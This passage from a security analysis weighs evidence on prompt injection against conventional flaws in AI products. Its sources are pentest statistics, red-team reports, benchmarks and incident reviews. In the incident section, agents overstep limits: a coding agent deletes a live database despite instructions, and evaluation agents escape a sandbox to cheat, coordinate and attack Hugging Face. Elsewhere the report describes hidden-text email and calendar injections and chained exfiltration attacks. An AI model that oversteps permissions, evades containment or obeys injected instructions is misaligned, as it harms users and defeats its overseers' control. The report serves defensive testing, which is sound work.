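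CyberCX (2026), an Australian firm, avoids this problem by counting the tests with at least one severe finding, meaning a flaw that could have let an attacker break into the organisation. Half of its tests of AI applications had one. The figure for web applications was 26%, according to Shadow AI Watch (2026), a site that summarised CyberCX's full report. So a second firm, with different customers and a different measure, also found AI products to be worse, by a factor of about two.

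CyberCX thinks the likely reason is that organisations adopt AI faster than they set up controls for it. The age of the products could also explain the result, since many web applications have been through several annual tests, with repairs after each, while many AI products are being tested for the first time. A fair comparison would be between new AI products and new products without AI, but neither firm has published one.

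Cobalt reported the same 32% in 2025 and 2026, and argues that the result therefore can't be a passing effect of inexperience. But the two figures probably share many findings, because the 2025 figure pooled AI tests from 2022 to early 2025 and the 2026 report covers five years of tests.

Two other firms have reported how often they found prompt injection itself. BreachLock (2026) found it in 28% of the AI applications it tested, and found at least one flaw from OWASP's list in all of them. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) says only that its testers found prompt injection "frequently", in a year with more than 100 assessments of products that included generative AI. BreachLock's 28% is surprisingly low if Schulhoff is right that every current model is breakable, because a tester who counted every successful manipulation should then report close to 100%. BreachLock's testers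 presumably recorded an injection only when it achieved something, or gave up early on some products.

### Where Cobalt's high-risk findings come from

Cobalt has published two breakdowns of its AI findings. *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) covers tests from 2024. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) adds a severity percentage for each category it names.

| Type of finding | Share of AI findings, 2024 | Share, 2026 dataset | Severity, 2026 dataset |
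|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | Not listed | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | Not listed | 0.5% | 50% |
| SQL injection | 19.4% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
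| Model denial of service | 5.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Not named | 32.8% | About 41% | Not given |

(Stored cross-site scripting means planting a script on a page that then runs in other users' browsers. Overreliance means trusting wrong answers.)

Cobalt doesn't define "severity" here or give the counts behind the percentages, but the 2026 figures all fit a total of 402 findings. Prompt injection would be 151 of them, with 52 severe (34.4%), and excessive agency would be 16, with 6 severe (37.5%). "Severity" therefore seems to mean the share of a category's findings that testers put in their top band. Some of the figures also seem to rest on very little data. Cobalt calls insecure plugin design and model theft "catastrophic when they land" based on a 50% severity figure, which appears to be one finding out of two.

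If the breakdown covers the same tests as the headline figure, prompt injection accounts for 12.9 of the 32 percentage points (0.376 × 0.344 = 0.129), or about 40% of all high-risk findings in AI tests. The other named categories together contribute about 6 points. The remaining 13 points, also about 40%, come from findings that Cobalt's article doesn't name.

Almost a third of those unnamed findings are high risk, which is close to the rate for prompt injection. Without prompt injection, about 31% of the findings in AI tests are still high risk. The difference between 31% and 34.4% is small enough to be chance in a sample this size. So prompt injection is the largest single source of high-risk findings in AI tests, but it doesn't explain why their share is so high.

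The argument over priorities depends a good deal on what the unnamed findings are. In the 2024 tests, SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting alone made up 29% of findings. If the unnamed part of the 2026 dataset is also mostly conventional, a conventional flaw in an AI product is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as the average finding across all of Cobalt's tests. That might be because AI products tend to have access to a lot of valuable data, or because testers on AI engagements don't bother to write up small conventional problems. But some of the unnamed findings could belong to model-related categories that Cobalt left out of its article.

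### The rise of prompt injection in Cobalt's tests

Prompt injection rose from 11.5% of findings in the earlier breakdown to 37.6% in the later one, and Cobalt's message changed with it. *The LLM Security Blind Spot*, which uses the earlier data, warns that SQL injection is still the most common finding and that teams building AI products are neglecting basic security. The later article calls prompt injection the "undisputed heavyweight champion" of language-model flaws.

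The 2024 percentages are consistent with a total of 165 findings, of which 32 would be SQL injection and 19 prompt injection. With numbers this small, one or two badly built products can determine the ranking. For example, a single application with ten vulnerable forms could account for nearly a third of the SQL injections.

The rise in prompt injection findings is too large to come from one customer, but it has several possible causes. Products may have become easier to attack as developers connected models to more sources of text. Testers may have become better at injection, or started to record attempts they would once have ignored. Customers may also have changed what they ask testers to cover. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advises companies to treat AI testing as a distinct discipline rather than fold it into their existing web and API tests. (An API is an interface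 through which programs call a service.) If the maker of the email assistant follows this advice, the missing ownership check on attachments will turn up in the web test, leaving mostly model-related findings in the AI test.

Nobody outside Cobalt can tell how much each of these contributed. A useful check would be to compare results across the two years for customers who bought the same scope in both.

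### Why so few AI findings get fixed

Cobalt's 2026 analysis found that owners had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, up from 21% a year earlier. This is still the lowest fix rate of any test type, compared with 77% for API tests. Cobalt also says that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one fixed, but this overstates its own data, in which 61.6% of the findings remain open, or 1.6 for every one fixed.

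In the press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames the low fix rate for LLM flaws mainly on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. The email assistant's maker would be in this position, since it rents its model. If Ollmann is right, the fix rates support testing for conventional flaws first, because a conventional flaw, once found, is about twice as likely to be repaired as an LLM flaw.

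But the 38% is the fix rate for AI tests as a whole, which find both kinds of flaw. Cobalt hasn't published separate rates for prompt injection and conventional flaws, such as SQL injection, in the same product. The breakdown does allow a rough check, because about 60% of high-risk AI findings are something other than prompt injection. If owners fixed no prompt injections at all, they would have to fix 64% of everything else to reach 38% overall (0.384 ÷ 0.6). That is below the 77% for APIs, and if they fixed some of the injections, the rate for the rest would be lower still. On these numbers, the impossibility of patching prompt injection can't fully explain the low fix rate. Owners also seem to be slower to fix other flaws in AI products, including some, such as excessive permissions, that they could fix in ordinary code.

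Cobalt's 2025 report suggests why. Security teams often join an AI project late, when there is pressure to launch, and companies accept the risk of leaving a flaw open. The people who have to fix the flaw may also lack experience with AI products. The newness of AI testing could matter too, because more of its findings are recent and owners have had less time to deal with them.

The average time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 days to 36 over the same year. Cobalt sees this as good news because it believes teams used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones. The fix rate also rose that year, which fits that explanation. The average counts only fixed flaws, so a company that fixed one easy flaw in a day and ignored the rest would have an average of one day.

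By contrast, around four in five of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected already had a fix. Maintainers of open-source software often publish an advisory only once they have a patch, so this share is weak evidence of how easy the flaws were to repair.

### What testers call prompt injection

Cobalt's published case descriptions file two different kinds of problem under prompt injection. In one test, its testers got an AI tutor for students to discuss human reproduction, which the tutor's makers considered unsuitable for the age group. The testers recommended better filters and a stricter system prompt. In another test, they got a financial company's fraud-detection model to reveal personal data and the names of database tables. Unlike the tutor's problem, this one could be partly fixed through permissions, by limiting the model's access to only the data fields it needed.

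Kroll tested a retailer's refund system in which customers upload a picture of their receipt and a model checks it. The testers laid text over the image, and the model approved the refund immediately when it should have passed the case to a person. Thacker makes an exception for this kind of product because the company is relying on the model's judgement. Ordinary code can still cap the amount the model may approve. At an online pharmacy, Kroll's testers got past a filter and made a chatbot give wrong information about drugs. The severity depends on whether an attacker could do this to another customer or only to themselves, which Kroll doesn't say.

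Kroll found a more conventional flaw in a health-insurance application. Testers could insert malicious code into the personalised brochure that the application's chatbot produced. The usual defence, whatever produced the text, is to clean the output before anyone opens it.

Shadow AI Watch reports that CyberCX's testers repeatedly found products that relied on the model to decide what each user was allowed to do. With the right prompt, a tester could get the model to treat them as a different user. This is much the same mistake as the missing ownership check that allowed the attachment to be stolen in the email assistant. The check belonged on the server, but the developers had put it in the prompt, where an attacker's text can override it.

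Kroll says that a prompt injection becomes potentially serious when a tester chains it with another flaw. Together with the cases above, this suggests that many of the 52 severe prompt injections in Cobalt's dataset are chained attacks that a conventional software fix can address. Cobalt could settle this by publishing the fix its testers recommended for each one.

### Microsoft's tests of its own products

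A Microsoft team attacks the company's own AI products before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. The targets included bare models and complete systems, such as assistants, plug-ins and applications with AI features. In 2021 the team mostly looked for flaws in applications, but a growing share of its operations since then has focused on harmful content, such as hate speech, which is separate from security.

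One of the team's lessons is that simple attacks are usually enough. Academic researchers have developed methods that use a model's internal numbers to calculate the most effective hostile input, but these need a lot of computing power and more access than most commercial products give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that handwritten prompts often worked just as well, and sometimes better. With one model that accepts images, the team only had to write the forbidden request on a picture. A tester with eight days can therefore try hostile emails on the assistant without being a machine-learning specialist.

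The team's more damaging attacks combined several steps. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language that was rare in the model's training data to find out which internal functions the product had. They then planted an injection that made the model write a script calling those functions. When the product ran the script, it sent out private user data.

Other products had flaws that didn't involve the model. The team examined a video-processing service that used an old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. This is called server-side request forgery, and the main remedy was to update FFmpeg. An automated version check could catch an outdated component like this without taking much of a tester's time.

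The team was blunter about priorities in a 2024 talk at BlueHat India, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*. The abstract says that prompt injection gets the attention but "traditional security failures are still top billing". Its first example, login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product, is plainly a conventional flaw. Its second is code execution through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) in a tool that runs code. That attack would count as chained here because it starts by manipulating the model.

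The remark is somewhat credible because Microsoft's team wasn't selling tests to anyone. But it is a judgement by experienced people, and no published count of findings supports it. It also dates from 2024, when fewer products let a model act by itself.

### Why the two records disagree

The three attacks on the email assistant show how the same product would look in each record:

| Attack | In public advisories | In a paid test |
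|---|---|---|
| Stolen attachment | Probably absent, because only one company runs the service | A high-risk finding, perhaps in a separate web test |
| False summary | Almost certainly absent | Prompt injection, with a rating that depends on the tester |
| Forwarded inbox | Present only if the flaw is in a shared package, probably under a conventional label | Prompt injection, excessive agency or both |

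The false summary is missing from advisories because an advisory names the versions of a product that have the flaw and, if possible, a version that doesn't. The tendency to follow instructions in emails can't be tied to particular versions because nearly every model has it. The Kiro Web record in CIRCL's database does have the prompt injection label, but in that case the injection let an attacker run commands, so Amazon had a specific flaw to fix.

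The forwarded inbox case can appear under different names in public advisories and paid test reports, because advisory writers describe the weakness a programmer has to repair, while testers often describe the attack they carried out. For example, Shifat and colleagues might find a chained flaw labelled as command injection in an advisory, while Cobalt's testers reported it as prompt injection.

Testers also find what their customers hire them to look for. Kroll bases its AI tests on OWASP's list, and Cobalt recommends the list as a minimum. Prompt injection is at the top of that list, so testers check every product thoroughly for it, whatever other weaknesses the product has. Advisories are biased the other way, toward conventional software flaws, because many come from researchers who read source code, where a call to an unsafe function is easy to spot but a model's susceptibility to manipulation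 isn't visible.

Cobalt, CyberCX, BreachLock and Kroll all sell AI tests and choose which figures to release. Selling specialised tests gives them a reason to stress that AI products are unusually dangerous in ways an ordinary test would miss. Cyentia's analysis is a partial safeguard, but it relies on ratings from Cobalt's own testers.

None of these firms reports how long its testers spent on each kind of flaw, which is the most serious gap for someone dividing up tester-days. Suppose testers spend six days on hostile prompts and find three high-risk flaws, then spend two days on everything else and find two. Prompt injection would make up 60% of the high-risk findings, but each of those flaws would have taken two days to find, compared with one day for each conventional flaw.

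## Controlled experiments on agents

In an experiment, unlike a paid test, researchers can decide in advance how much effort goes into each kind of attack and publish the figure. They can send the same hostile text to an agent a thousand times, or change one part of the agent and keep the rest the same. This makes experiments the best way to test whether model-level attacks become more dangerous as agents gain autonomy and tools.

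### How researchers set up an experiment

To run an experiment on the email assistant, researchers would give it working copies of its tools and a task, such as summarising the morning's mail. They would plant hostile text where an outsider could put it, in this case in an incoming email. Before starting, they would also define what counts as a successful attack, such as the assistant sending a particular file to a particular address.

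The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents writing code or acting as personal assistants. In each recording, the agent reads something that any attacker could have written, at any length. The test replays the recording up to that point on the model under test, and an automated attacker called Shade writes the planted text. The attack succeeds if the model then carries out the attacker's goal. Gray Swan chose only goals that a model can achieve in one turn. This keeps the scoring simple but probably leaves out attacks like the forwarded inbox, where the agent must search the mailbox before sending anything.

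Other tests use a stricter definition of success. In a competition that drew more than 272,000 attempts, Gray Swan asked participants to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. An attack that made the agent forward a file would not count if the agent mentioned this in its summary, though it might count in the test with Shade.

A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent useless. An assistant that refuses to read any mail, for example, has a rate of zero. According to Zorz, standard retraining can teach agents to give up whenever data looks suspicious. The researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH therefore also measured how many tasks their retrained agent finished when nobody was attacking it. It finished 64.95%, slightly more than the 61.86% before retraining.

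The AI Risk Quadrant, a mid-2026 review of 100 AI agents, scored the agents rather than experimenting on them. It rated each one on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do, and how strong its defences were. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) makes the review sound like an experiment, saying that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". The 11% are the agents with many ways in and strong defences to match. An agent with few ways in would fall outside the 11% even if it were quite safe.

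### How repetition changes a success rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, the chance is about 63% over 100 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's pre-release tests, points out that an attacker can send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes. A thousand attempts is therefore not many for an email attack, and one success may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose files they get.

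However, real attempts aren't independent, and published results show how much this matters. Anthropic gives rates for several Claude models after one, 10 and 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports an earlier test in which attackers had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Rate if attempts were independent | Measured rate |
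|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the rate every time. For Opus 4.6 it predicts 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured rate was below 80% even after 200. The likely reason is that each single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios that differ a lot. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the one weak scenario and none of the others, so the rate is 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts.

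The Opus 4.6 figures fit a test with 14 scenarios, in which attacks eventually succeeded in 11 (78.6%) and failed on all 200 attempts in the other three. The maker of the email assistant can't tell from an average whether its own product is more like the 11 or the three, so it has to run the attacks on the assistant itself.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and is the same for every model. But a developer can train a model to resist the attacks on it, and a real attacker who fails will try something else.

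The standard reference on this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the study behind Schulhoff's criticism of guardrails. Most of the 12 published defences it covered failed more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of them had reported near-zero attack success rates. The US agency NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also concluded from its first agent-hijacking experiments that tests need to be adaptive.

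Even a good list of attacks needs updating. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic released Opus 5, attacks' success rate against it on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September system card, the rate was 4.8%. The rate for Fable 5 also rose, from 2.8% to 6.5%. The main known change was that Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark results. Some of the safeguards in the test had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

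The benchmark now contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked across several models. Models used in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the published rates measure how well attacks written for other models work on a new one. An attacker who spent a week working directly on the new model would probably succeed more often.

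Since 2025, developers have started to train AI models to do this work. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan's Shade is another example.

Automated attackers can run thousands of attempts, but many may be the same attack in new words. This probably happened in the experiment where the larger collection gave the weaker defence. One repeated attack was to tell the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but Zorz explains that these measured only differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

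A low success rate or a high attack count can be misleading when many of the attacks use the same technique. A model that resists 5,000 automated attacks may have faced only a dozen techniques. To judge how well an agent was tested, a tester needs to know how many different techniques the attacker used.

### Results for recent models

Models have become much harder to manipulate. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives these attack success rates for agents using a web browser:

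| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

Attackers succeeded in one of 148 tests against Mythos Preview. They succeeded in 119 against Opus 4.6, assuming it faced the same 148 tests. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 later had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but with a sample of that size, the failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

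On the updated Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Most of the successful attacks were on agents operating a computer through its screen. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that in one respect it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

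OpenAI's figures show that indirect injections succeed far more often than direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked about 0.05% of the time and its indirect attacks 3.77%. For the next generation, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores that imply success rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the main concern for the email assistant, because its users have little reason to attack their own mailboxes.

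The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. PromptArmor sells security products and has an interest in finding attacks that others miss, but its claim also implies that other benchmarks are no longer useful for that model.

Anthropic and OpenAI used different attacks in different scenarios, so these numbers don't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly 30 times as resistant as GPT-6 Sol. Even testing models with the same attacker can be unfair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against comparing models on Shade's results, because Shade trained against Claude models and its attacks may work less well on others. Both sets of figures are also for earlier versions, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

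Differences within a single test are more informative. In *AgentCanary* (2026), attack success rates ranged from about 2% to about 98% depending on the model. Changing the style of the planted text raised the rate for one model by seven percentage points and lowered it by the same amount for another. The maker of the email assistant might reduce its exposure more by renting a different model than by testing for several days.

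The recent results don't refute the main point of *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is that a defence can look nearly perfect until someone attacks it specifically. Several of the lowest rates above come from fixed lists of attacks. An attacker probably has to work much harder now, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much harder, such as the hours a skilled person needs to break each new model.

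### Whether tools and autonomy raise the danger

The danger of an attack depends on how likely it is to work and how much harm it can do. More tools clearly increase the harm, since an assistant that can only read mail can't forward it to a stranger, whatever the model outputs. It's less obvious that more tools or more autonomy make the model easier to manipulate.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt when it operated a computer through its screen. A coding agent can be quite powerful, so the number of things an agent can do doesn't seem to determine how easily attacks on it succeed. Although VentureBeat describes the attack as the same in both settings, Anthropic evaluates coding and computer use separately, so the tasks and the attacks probably differed too, and either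 could explain the gap.

A better experiment changes one thing at a time. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, proposes a method of this kind based on a study of 14 models. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing autonomy itself. The researchers built one agent, gave it 20 scenarios, and ran four studies, each of which varied a single factor:

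- How far into the task the agent met the hostile text. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60% of the time at the first step and never at the fourth or fifth.
- The model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4o-mini.
- The style of the hostile text, with four versions.
- The maximum number of turns the agent could take, which was five in the other three studies.

A limit on turns is only one part of autonomy, and the researchers didn't vary the agent's permissions or whether it had to ask before acting. Their results are also weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is small and old. With 20 scenarios, even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The scoring was also crude, since a program checked the output for a particular string.

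Each comparison with and without safeguards also uses the same model. In the browser tests, safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 80% to 7%, which is more than Schulhoff's criticism of guardrails would suggest. They were less effective when attackers had 200 attempts on the agent that operated a computer, reducing the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, or from 11 scenarios to 8 if there were 14. Anthropic now checks the content going into the model and the actions coming out, so an attack has to get past two separate layers.

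Autonomy can make conventional flaws worse as well. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but the ordinary software around the model didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake one and make the assistant read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. Even if autonomy makes attacks on the model more dangerous, that alone doesn't justify moving testing days away from conventional flaws, because autonomy may make those more dangerous too.

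A direct test of the claim would vary permissions while keeping the model and the attacks the same. Researchers could build four versions of the email assistant: one that only reads mail, one that sends after the user approves, one that sends freely to existing contacts, and one that sends to anyone. They would give each version the same hostile emails and count how often the model tried to send the file and how often the file left the mailbox. If the model tried equally often across versions but the file left more often, tools would be increasing the harm without making the model easier to fool. None of the experiments above did this, so the claim is well supported for harm but mostly untested for how easily the model is fooled.

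### What experiments leave out

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. An attack that works 10% of the time but is tried once a year succeeds about once a decade, while one that works 0.1% of the time but is tried 10,000 times a year succeeds about ten times a year. Experiments can measure the success rate but not the number of attempts, although researchers have found hostile instructions on real web pages, so some people are trying.

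Experiments also skip much of an attacker's work. Researchers put the hostile text where the agent will read it, whereas a real attacker may have to get past a spam filter and then wait for the user to ask the agent for a summary. But a criminal can spend months on one valuable target, far longer than most experiments last.

The experiments also don't measure what an attacker would gain. In Gray Swan's tests, an attack counts as a success once the agent achieves the assigned goal. A real criminal would still have to find a buyer for the stolen file or move the money before the bank notices. Criminals may ignore an agent that is easy to manipulate if they can earn more from stolen passwords.

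The biggest omission for someone dividing up tester-days is that these experiments include only attacks on the model. A direct comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same agent and eight days each. One team could attack only through the model, and the other could use anything except the model. The researchers would compare what each team stole and how many days it took.

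## Attacks recorded against products in use

Public records of attacks on AI products mix hostile text that someone has found, weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated, and confirmed harm to victims. News reports often fail to distinguish between these. Fox News, for example, wrote that hackers "briefly weaponized" ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to steal Gmail data with an invisible prompt. But the same article says that researchers at the security firm Radware discovered the weakness and that OpenAI patched it in August 2025 after hearing about it, which suggests a demonstration rather than a theft.

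### Hostile instructions on web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results.

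Most of the real injections were pranks or experiments by individual website owners. One told visiting AI assistants to change their tone. Some businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and one site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several told the assistant to delete all files on the user's machine. Google thought these were unlikely to work and found few signs of attackers using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

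Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint found the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

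Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the totals that Google left out. They searched for 3,963 phrases in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). After removing false matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two indexes of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The true number is higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording and most other languages.

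| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

(Some injections have more than one purpose.)

The most common wording is an instruction to the AI to return random numbers. Site operators placed about 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many seem to be protecting their content from automated collection. Of the 13 data-theft attempts, nine target the system prompt and four target other secrets. Another 157 injections contain destructive commands, such as deleting a database table.

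Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models 0.6%. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

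Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received only the page's plain text, but 1.1% when they received the full HTML code. Failed runs explain part of that gap, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly when the page was too long for the model. But models also followed 1.1% of injections when they received a compact snapshot of the page's structure, and few of those runs failed. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that some of the text was hidden. If the maker of the email assistant converts emails to plain text before giving them to the model, white-on-white instructions could therefore become more effective.

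The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Most of the injections were crude, and nobody had adapted them to these models. The models also had no tools, so an injection that counted as successful might only make the model write its summary in German.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started to build products for this kind of attack. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

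The email tool uses white text on a white background, as in the false summary. The calendar tool may be more dangerous for an assistant like this one. It puts instructions in the agenda of a meeting invitation, which the victim's calendar adds before the victim accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings then reads the instructions, which are to upload financial data and delete the prompt afterwards.

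Some of the tools may not work. One inserts an instruction to send out all spreadsheets into a PDF file, but in a part that an agent may never read. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. It suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection while tricking people still works so well. Underhill (2026) noted in November, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was using these attacks widely.

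Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits from demand for protection against such tools. Still, the advertisements for these tools show that some criminals expect to find buyers. A tester can copy the methods with little effort, and any test of an assistant that reads calendars should include a hostile calendar invitation.

### Five incidents compared

Incidents with real consequences have a wider range of causes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agents causing harm. The researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five recent models on each rebuild. For nearly every incident, they also ran the models on a matching copy without the suspected cause. Three of the incidents below come from their collection.

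| Incident | Entry point | Step that caused the harm | Test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | A wrongly configured cloud database | The database exposed users' messages | Conventional: request another user's messages |
| postmark-mcp | An update to an email add-on for agents | The new code sent users' email to an outsider | Conventional: check whether the product accepts changed components without a review |
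| Grok wallet | A public post in Morse code | An agent made a transfer that Grok had relayed | Either: write hostile posts, or send the payment tool an unauthorised request |
| Replit | None, since nobody attacked | The agent deleted a live database | Conventional: check which databases the agent can change |
| Hugging Face | Weaknesses in an OpenAI test environment | Escaped agents reached internal data and credentials | Conventional: try to get out of the test environment |

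*Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' messages to someone else's model, exposed 300 million messages from 25 million users. The app's makers had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. A tester with an ordinary account could probably have found the flaw in an hour. The exposure doesn't prove that a criminal copied the messages.

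*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that the publisher of the postmark-mcp package released 15 clean versions before adding code that stole email. The attack did not require manipulating a model, because users had installed the package and their agents used it as intended. A penetration test of any of the first 15 versions would have found nothing wrong.

A tester could still have checked whether the product detects changes to a component. Wang and colleagues reproduced a similar case, in which a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the product stored only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at each use. For postmark-mcp, the fingerprint would also have to cover the code, because that is what the publisher changed.

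The Grok incident was a chained prompt injection that caused a real loss. In 2026, a trader posted a message in Morse code, and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, relayed it to an agent that could spend from a crypto wallet. The agent sent out billions of tokens, though that count is a poor measure of their value. The trader didn't need the wallet's private key, the secret that normally authorises a payment. Grok could have refused to relay the message, or the payment agent could have refused to take orders from a chatbot's public posts. In the rebuilt version of the incident, none of the five recent models repeated Grok's mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, did.

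In the Replit incident of July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission. According to the report of the incident, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving models a routine bug to fix. The models wiped the live database's records in about half of the sessions when the software's own tests ran on that database, but in none of the 15 sessions when the tests used a temporary one.

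The Hugging Face incident began in July 2026 with OpenAI's security evaluations, which ran tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated environments. Some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. They found a route through an internal store of software packages, and one of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They reached internal datasets and service credentials over a weekend.

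No human attacker directed the agents, so the escape was neither a prompt injection nor an ordinary break-in. But it depended on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's infrastructure that testers could have looked for without manipulating a model. Instructing the agents would have been a weak substitute for such testing. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first stage and forbade the agents to message one another, 39 of the 50 agents that couldn't finish their task still posted on the board.

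### How often injection causes the harm

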